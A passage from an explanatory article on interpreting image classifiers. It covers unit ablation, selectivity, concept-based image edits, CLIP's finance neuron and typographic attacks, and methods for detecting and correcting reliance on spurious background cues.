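Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the damage from removing a unit is concentrated in a few classes, so an overall average hides it. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and 15 points on "bedroom". Accuracy on "waterfall" fell by 50 points when they removed a waterfall unit. A 50-point loss in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

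The pattern held across the last convolutional layer. For more than half of its units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Removing a more selective unit lowered overall accuracy less, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but it lowered accuracy more on the class that the unit affected most.

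Part of this could be chance, since the largest of 365 drops will be sizeable even if the changes are random. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random mixtures of units. Removing a mixture lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a single unit did. They also removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

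One of their experiments comes close to testing labels. They trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be hurt most by removing a unit, using only the unit's IoU scores for all the concepts. It was trained on units from three trained copies of AlexNet and was right for 38.7% of the units in two other copies, far better than guessing among 365 classes. But Broden's concepts include scenes as well as objects, so some of the correct predictions may have come from just matching a "waterfall" unit to the "waterfall" class.

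The two sides also define "selective" by class, which doesn't quite fit concept labels. Suppose a unit detects walls perfectly, and its mean activation is 4 on half of the classes and 0 on the rest. For any class with a mean of 4, the mean over the other classes is about 2, so the unit's class selectivity is only (4 − 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.33. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features other than classes, so their results can't show whether a good wall detector matters.

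### Networks trained without selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised the average class selectivity of the units.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two points. Even small increases in selectivity lowered accuracy, and larger ones eventually reduced it to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

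The training penalty could have moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units instead of removing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the mixture with the highest class selectivity. That mixture's selectivity also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly depended on the penalty. The exception matters for reading class weights because the classifier takes its input from the last of those layers. As with rotated units, a network could still be accurate by combining unselective units, but the label on any one unit would probably explain less.

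*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) takes these results to mean that class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring". This is a fair warning against assuming that every good classifier contains units worth labelling. But the waterfall unit shows that a network can depend heavily on a selective unit it has learned. Anyone explaining a network needs to know what that network does, even if a different one could do without such units.

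### When ablation gives the wrong impression

Leavitt and Morcos warn that a property can seem unimportant because several units share it. Suppose "ski resort" leads "glacier" by 3 points, and two "snow" units each contribute 2 points to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays the same, and testing units one at a time would suggest that snow doesn't matter. Removing both changes the answer. Units with similar labels or highly correlated activations should therefore be removed together as well as separately.

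The replacement value matters too. Morcos and colleagues found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting units to their average activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because zero is a common value after ReLU, whereas fixing a unit at its average makes it active on images where it would normally be inactive. Other networks may behave differently, so it is worth trying both values.

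### Fixing errors by removing one unit

Wong and colleagues used ablation to look for the causes of individual mistakes. They could correct over 30% of their sparse classifier's errors on ImageNet by setting a single unit to zero in each case. They then asked crowd workers whether the responsible pattern was in the picture. The workers saw two synthetic images, one of what activates the top unit for the wrong class and one for the top unit of the correct class, but not the class names.

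| Unit shown for the wrong class | Workers said it matched the picture | Workers said it matched better than the unit for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| The problematic unit | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| A randomly chosen unit | 16.6% | 10.6% |

The random units make this result much more convincing because they show that workers weren't simply accepting any pattern they saw. In most cases, the unit had probably responded to something visible. Such a finding can suggest a remedy. For example, one problematic unit responded to red tips, so Wong and colleagues propose adding training pictures of maracas without red tips.

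The 30% figure needs a similar comparison. Many wrong answers win by only a narrow margin, and a sparse classifier depends on few units, so removing one can change the result. If removing a single unit also changed 30% of correct answers, the figure would be better evidence of the classifier's fragility than of what causes its errors.

### Copying and pasting concepts

Mu and Andreas tested labels by editing pictures. Their ResNet-18 has a linear classifier directly after the labelled units, so they could list the units with the largest weights for a class and the formulas describing them. They looked for units that seemed to combine unrelated concepts or to support a class for a questionable reason, then edited a picture to exploit the unit's formula.

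The blue-water edit mentioned earlier, aimed at a unit that detects water that isn't blue, changed the answer from "swimming hole" to "grotto" in many of the four networks tested. Another edit targeted the "clean room" unit that also responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but only in the ResNet-18 that had already been examined.

The grotto edit worked in more networks than the igloo edit, but the other networks don't contain the ResNet-18's water unit. They may have similar units, or they may have learned in some other way that grottoes tend to have blue water. The grotto edit is therefore better evidence about the training photographs, which all four networks shared, than about one unit. Mu and Andreas draw the same conclusion about the data. The igloo edit is more specific to the ResNet-18, as we would expect if its effect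 came from an odd unit that the other networks lack.

They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. If an object was too small, the answer didn't change. Above that size, the igloo changed the answer fairly reliably, but a similar edit that turned "street" into "fire escape" was less reliable. An edit that works at only one size and position is weak evidence for a concept, since the concept's label doesn't include a size or position.

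Even a reliable edit may work for the wrong reason. The igloo covers part of the corridor, adds a large white area and changes hundreds of units. Because the classifier is linear, we can calculate how much of the effect comes from the unit that inspired the edit. Suppose "corridor" leads by 2 points before the edit and "clean room" leads by 1 point afterwards, a change of 3 points. Here are two versions of what the igloo unit might have done:

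| | Rise in the igloo unit's activation | Weight for "clean room" minus weight for "corridor" | Share of the change | Lead of "clean room" with the unit held at its old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit plays a small part | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 of 3 points | 0.4 |
| Unit decides the answer | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 of 3 points | −0.5 |

In both versions, the edit changes the answer as predicted, but in the first, the answer would have changed even if the igloo unit had not responded. Researchers can tell the two versions apart by combining the edit with an ablation, pasting in the igloo while holding the unit at its old value.

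### Editing an image without changing its concepts

An edit can also change the units' activations without changing the visible concepts. Bau and colleagues used an existing attack method to alter the pixels of a correctly classified picture of a ski resort so slightly that it looked the same to a person. VGG-16 then classified it as a bedroom. The alteration had weakened the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and strengthened those of units for beds, people's heads and sofas, in places where the picture showed none of these.

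Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the false one. This supports the link from these units to their classes, since the attack changed the same units without using the units' labels or ablation rankings. But the attack also shows how the link from concept to unit can fail. For the attacked picture, "bedroom, because of the bed" would be a fair account of the network's computation, even though it misdescribes the scene.

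### The finance unit in CLIP

In 2021, OpenAI reported that unit 1330 in one version of CLIP responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. The researchers got the model to classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to it.

The researchers thought of the unit as a "finance" unit, a broad description that was useful because it covered the response to written symbols as well as to objects. A label such as "piggy bank" would not have suggested the response to symbols, and a probe dataset of ordinary photographs might not have revealed it.

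Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted a sparse linear classifier to CLIP's units to see how the units combine to recognise ImageNet classes. The classifier used only three units per class on average. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring answers for 56.4% of images, which is poor for an ImageNet classifier but very good for one that a person can read in full. Bird units supported classes such as "magpie" and "albatross", and string-instrument units supported "violin" and "banjo".

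To measure how often added text could fool the model, they printed it at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

| Text added | Intended class | Pixels changed | Pictures given the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

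The classifier in this test gave the right answer for 74.2% of the unaltered pictures, too many for it to have been the sparse three-unit classifier. The units' roles are easy to read in the sparse classifier, but the attack rates were measured on this more accurate one, which may combine the units differently.

Testing 1,000 pictures is much better than showing a single dog, because the sampling error on the 36.4% is only about three points either way. But the pieces of text were selected from those that worked. Goh and colleagues found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for units that responded to text, and found "shark" by trying the short class names one after another. The "shark" search shows that effective text can be found without reading any units. The dollar signs are better evidence for a reading of unit 1330 because they aren't a class name, but they also affect other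 units, so the attack rate alone doesn't show how much of the change passed through that unit.

### What a hand-picked success shows

A successful edit shows that a reading led to at least one correct prediction. That may be enough for an engineer looking for faults, because a dog classified as a piggy bank is a fault whatever caused it. The edit is much weaker evidence that the readings of the network's other units are right.

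Readers can't judge a paper that shows three striking examples without knowing how many edits were tried. If an edit has a 5% chance of producing the predicted answer by accident, someone who tries 50 such edits will get at least one success 92% of the time, even if every label is wrong.

A systematic test of a network's readings would need at least the following:

1. **Choose units by a rule.** Draw them at random, or take every unit whose contribution exceeds a set size. Include units with ordinary labels, not just the surprising ones.
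2. **Write down the predictions first.** For each edit, state which class score should rise or fall and by roughly how much.
3. **Use many pictures.** Vary the size and position of the edit, and report the failures.
4. **Make control edits.** Paste an unrelated object of the same size and similar colour in the same place. For ablation, remove random units with similar activation levels.
5. **Measure the unit.** Check that its activation changed as predicted, then repeat the edit with the unit held at its old value.

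Such a test could measure how often each of the two links fails. If adding snow often fails to activate the "snow" units, their labels are wrong. If the units activate but the classifier's answer doesn't change, their contributions may be too small to matter, or other units may have offset them.

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, removed the choice of units by testing all 2,048 in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. They started with a unit and looked for the visual change that went with it:

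1. Generate a picture with StyleGAN-XL, an image generator that covers all the ImageNet classes, and record the ResNet-50's activations on it.
2. Change the activation of one unit.
3. Use a linear regression to translate the changed activations into the generator's own code, and generate a new picture.
4. Measure how nine labelled parts, such as ears, legs and snouts, have changed in area, brightness, smoothness, shape and angle.
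5. Give the new picture to the classifier and record the change in the probability of the original class.

They did this for five dog breeds, with 100 pictures of each. Some units affected mainly one part, such as the ears or legs, but most changed several at once. For some breeds, changing a single unit shifted the average probability by more than 0.15, and a few units did so for several breeds. No unit had that much effect on the Border collie. One of the influential units changed the dog's colour and snout length, and could change the predicted breed.

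This method covers every unit and doesn't rely on anyone's idea of a good edit. However, the changes pass through the regression and the generator, and either may alter more than the chosen unit. If longer snouts usually go with larger heads in the generated pictures, the test may change both, making both seem tied to the unit. Comparing all the activations for the old and new pictures would show how specific each change was. Wehrheim and colleagues also caution that their method isn't yet ready for real photographs and doesn't currently work for vision transformers.

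## Find reliance on backgrounds and other unwanted cues

A network can classify a picture correctly for a reason that will fail elsewhere. If most training photographs of drakes (male ducks) show water, the network may learn to treat water as evidence for "drake". Accuracy on test photographs won't reveal this, because most of the drakes there are on water too. Reading the units behind a class can, and this is probably the method's most practical use. It takes four steps:

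1. Pick a class and compute each unit's mean contribution over the images that the network assigns to it.
2. Take the units at the top of the list.
3. Show people the images that activate each unit most, and ask whether the shared pattern belongs to the object or its surroundings.
4. Add the pattern to other pictures, or remove it from pictures of the class, and measure how the predictions change.

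Researchers use the term "spurious cue" for a pattern that accompanies an object without being part of it. Relying on such a cue isn't always a fault, since people use context too, and water is fair evidence for a duck. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a cue harmful only if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent.

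### Images from two classes

The third step is difficult because the marimba photographs that most activate a unit may all show wooden bars, parallel lines and a player's hands, although only one of these activates the unit. Wong and colleagues therefore showed workers images from two classes at once. For both the dense and the sparse classifier of a ResNet-50, they drew 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet classes that shared a unit with a substantial weight for each class. Workers saw the three images from each class that most activated the unit, for example three marimbas and three ice lollies. These six images have little in common, so a pattern they share is more likely to be what the unit responds to.

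Five workers per task reported whether they saw a common pattern, described it in their own words, and judged separately for each class whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. They found a pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse classifier than for the dense one, and judged a smaller fraction of the sparse classifier's patterns to be spurious. The most frequent descriptions of the sparse classifier's patterns were about the colour and shape of objects, not backgrounds.

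The researchers then tested some of the spurious patterns by editing pictures. They marked a region in a picture from another class and blended in a chain-link fence or water from a web image search. The sparse classifier then predicted "ballplayer" for the fence and "snorkel" for the water. According to *Debuggable Deep Networks*, a blog post about the work, the fence was added to pictures of basketball and tennis that the network had classified correctly. Wong and colleagues describe the edits as consistently successful but give no success rate. The edits confirm that the classifier relies on these two cues, but not that it relies on the others workers marked as spurious.

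Pairing classes also hides any cue that supports just one class, because workers only see units that matter to two classes.

### The top five units for each class

For each class they examined in *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) ranked the units of a robust ResNet-50 by mean contribution over the training images that the network assigned to that class. They included correctly classified images because a network that relies on a spurious cue can still be right on nearly every image.

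For each of 232 ImageNet classes, workers judged the top five units. They saw a heatmap for each image and a version altered to activate the unit more strongly, to make clear which pattern was meant. Of the 1,160 combinations of class and unit, workers judged 160 (14%) to be spurious, affecting 93 classes (40%). For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. The 232 classes included those with the highest and lowest accuracy, so the 40% may not hold for ImageNet as a whole. Spurious units were also more common in fourth and fifth place than in the first three, which suggests that a longer list would have revealed more.

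Singla and Feizi added random noise to the region where a unit was active to measure how much that region affected predictions. For "drake", an ordinary ResNet-50 was 95.4% accurate. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

The drake result is striking, but noisy water is still recognisable as water, so the test measures sensitivity to damage in a region rather than the effect of removing the cue. The researchers chose noise because a blacked-out region would be unlike anything in the training data. Across all the classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones. This suggests that they rely no more on the object than on its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the surroundings alone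 would be enough for them to predict the class.

### Cues that appear in only some images

Ranking units by their mean contribution can miss a cue that is strong but uncommon. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in about 15% of the training images for "hummingbird". Suppose a "feeder" unit adds 6 points to the score in those images and nothing in the rest. Its mean contribution is 0.9, so it would fall outside the top five if five other units each added about 1.5 points in every image. But its contribution has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so it would stand out in a search for contributions that vary between images.

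Neuhaus and colleagues therefore searched for variation. Let $g_k = w_{c,k}\,a_k$ be the contribution of unit $k$ on an image, and $\bar g_k$ its mean over the training images of the class. Principal component analysis finds the mixtures of units, $\mathbf{v}_1, \mathbf{v}_2, \dots$, along which the contributions vary most. The class score then splits exactly:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k \bar g_k + \sum_l \alpha_l, \quad\text{where}\quad \alpha_l = \Big(\sum_k v_{l,k}\Big)\Big(\sum_k v_{l,k}\,(g_k - \bar g_k)\Big)$$

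Each $\alpha_l$ is the contribution of one mixture, measured against the average image of the class.

For each of the 128 mixtures that varied most, the researchers altered a plain grey image to raise $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten mixtures whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If an image for a bird class showed a feeder and no bird, the cue was probably harmful. One researcher judged all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second checked the results, which left 322 spurious cues in 233 classes. By their count, the approach based on single units had found 630 cues in 357 classes, but its looser criterion didn't require the cue to work alone.

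To test this on real photographs, the researchers took 100 of the cues and collected 75 pictures of each without the object. Networks classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, even when the feeders had bees on them and "bee" was also a class. They classified graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus as koalas. These photographs are stronger evidence than edited images because nothing has been pasted in or covered up.

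The collection doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, because the researchers only accepted pictures that at least two of four networks had assigned to the wrong class. An ordinary photograph of a bird feeder is less likely to fool a network.

### Correct the classifier

Once somebody has identified a harmful mixture, Neuhaus and colleagues' SpuFix method subtracts its contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive, without retraining the network. To transfer the fix to another network, they look for the direction in that network's contributions that varies most closely with the original mixture.

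The table gives the results on their photographs. AUC is the probability that a network assigns a higher class probability to a real picture of the class than to a picture with only the cue, so 1 is perfect.

| Network | AUC before | AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
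| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| EVA-G, a large transformer | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The SpuFix correction helps the robust network, in which the researchers found the cues, far more than it helps the others. More varied training data helped ConvNeXt-L more than SpuFix did, perhaps because the larger ImageNet has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders.

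The same mixtures helped to select the photographs, which could make the correction look more effective than it is, so the researchers also collected 30 pictures of feeders, canals and flags without using any network. The robust network gave the spurious answer for 21 of them before the correction and 7 after it.

Both searches used robust networks because their units are easier to visualise, but such networks may not be typical. Moayeri (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, found that robust training makes ResNets more sensitive to the background relative to the foreground. An ordinary network may therefore not rely on a cue found in a robust one, so the cue needs to be tested in the ordinary network too.

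The other option is to retrain the network. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the earlier dataset to all 1,000 classes and used it to train networks to rely on core regions. This raised accuracy by 12 points on images with noise in the other regions, without reducing accuracy on clean images. But Li (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, warns that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others, so the search for shortcuts needs repeating after every correction.

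### Newer vision models

Larger and newer models still use spurious cues. Singla and colleagues tested 42 models and found transformers more sensitive to these cues than convolutional networks, while Neuhaus and colleagues saw no clear trend by architecture. Training may matter more than architecture. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed image patches one at a time and found that transformers with the same architecture relied on spurious cues to very different degrees depending on how they were trained. Language models that accept images also use these cues. All those tested in *SpurLens* (2025) recognised objects less well when the usual cues were missing, by amounts that varied greatly between classes.

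Two recent methods reduce the human work. The first, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026), starts from misclassified images and calculates the small change in the activations that would help to correct each mistake. A concept is probably a spurious cue if this change tends to add it when the network has missed the class and remove it when the network has wrongly chosen the class. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of training birds appear on the background that matches their type. The method relies on errors, so it could miss a cue that has not yet caused any.

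In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) approximate a transformer's MLP layers with sparse features. They read the connections between features from fixed weights and adjust each connection for how often its two features are active together. Across 50 ImageNet classes, replacing the ten most important features for a class with their averages lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while replacing random features did not lower it. The connections therefore matter to the predictions, but this test doesn't show which of them are spurious.

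### Experts and mammograms

Unlike a fence, which crowd workers can recognise, a medical image needs an expert to interpret it. In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-152 to classify patches of mammograms as normal, benign or malignant. For each class, they selected the 20 units that most often ranked highly by maximum activation times class weight. A radiologist and a medical physicist examined these 60 units, and at least one of the two experts could name a medical pattern for 45 of them. The names included "spiculation" (spikes radiating from a mass) and "benign vascular calcifications".

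For one mammogram that the network wrongly classified as malignant, the most influential unit detected calcified blood vessels, which are harmless. A radiologist who saw that explanation would have reason to distrust the classification.

Wu and colleagues did only limited validation. They compared the unit names with radiologists' reports, using a score for how similar the words are in meaning. The average was 0.627 for the most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight. Most mammogram reports use similar words, so it is hard to tell whether these scores are good without a comparison, such as the scores for other patients' reports. The study showed that experts can name many of the units, but it didn't remove any units or edit any images to test whether the diagnoses depend on the named patterns.

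The ranking is only approximate because a ResNet averages each activation map. A unit that reaches 10 at one of 49 positions and is zero elsewhere averages about 0.2. With equal weights, it would outrank a unit that is 1 everywhere by a factor of ten, even though it would contribute only a fifth as much to the score.

### What an empty list means

If a network reliably labels pictures of feeders without birds "hummingbird", it has a fault, whatever else it has learned. Finding no such cue is much weaker evidence that the network has none, because even a careful search can miss many. The earlier search of single units found no spurious cue for 46 of the 100 classes in Neuhaus and colleagues' photographs, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". The comparison of the two searches isn't entirely fair, since the photographs may favour cues that only the later one could find.

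Suppose 30% of 1,000 classes have a harmful cue, and a search misses 46% of these but never raises a false alarm. It would return an empty list for the 700 classes without a harmful cue and for 138 classes with one, so about one in six of the classes with empty lists would have a harmful cue.

Lists of this kind will probably miss some cues. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach may miss cues with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. Vitry and colleagues had trouble detecting the gender cue in a network that had learned to associate blond hair with women, because none of their concepts corresponded closely to gender. A cue can also be spread over so many units that none ranks highly.

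A network can also rely on the absence of a cue. In one collection of skin photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues point out that a network can learn to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy, while the usual correction only trains it to ignore visible patches. Photographs without patches contain no region for an annotator to mark as spurious or for the correction to act on.

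Ablation also can't settle whether a classifier relies on an unwanted cue. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an attention head in a chest X-ray classifier that responds to annotation marks in the corners of images. Removing the head changed 4.9% of predictions on images with the marks and 5.2% on images without them, a difference well within chance. The diagnoses may not depend on the marks, or other heads may carry the same information.

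Testing likely cues directly is therefore worthwhile, even if no unit points to them. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* tests cues by hiding one kind of object at a time in images with outlined objects. In one network, hiding the people changed the prediction for "tennis racket" 63% of the time. Such a test can catch a cue spread over many units, but only if somebody has outlined it in the images.
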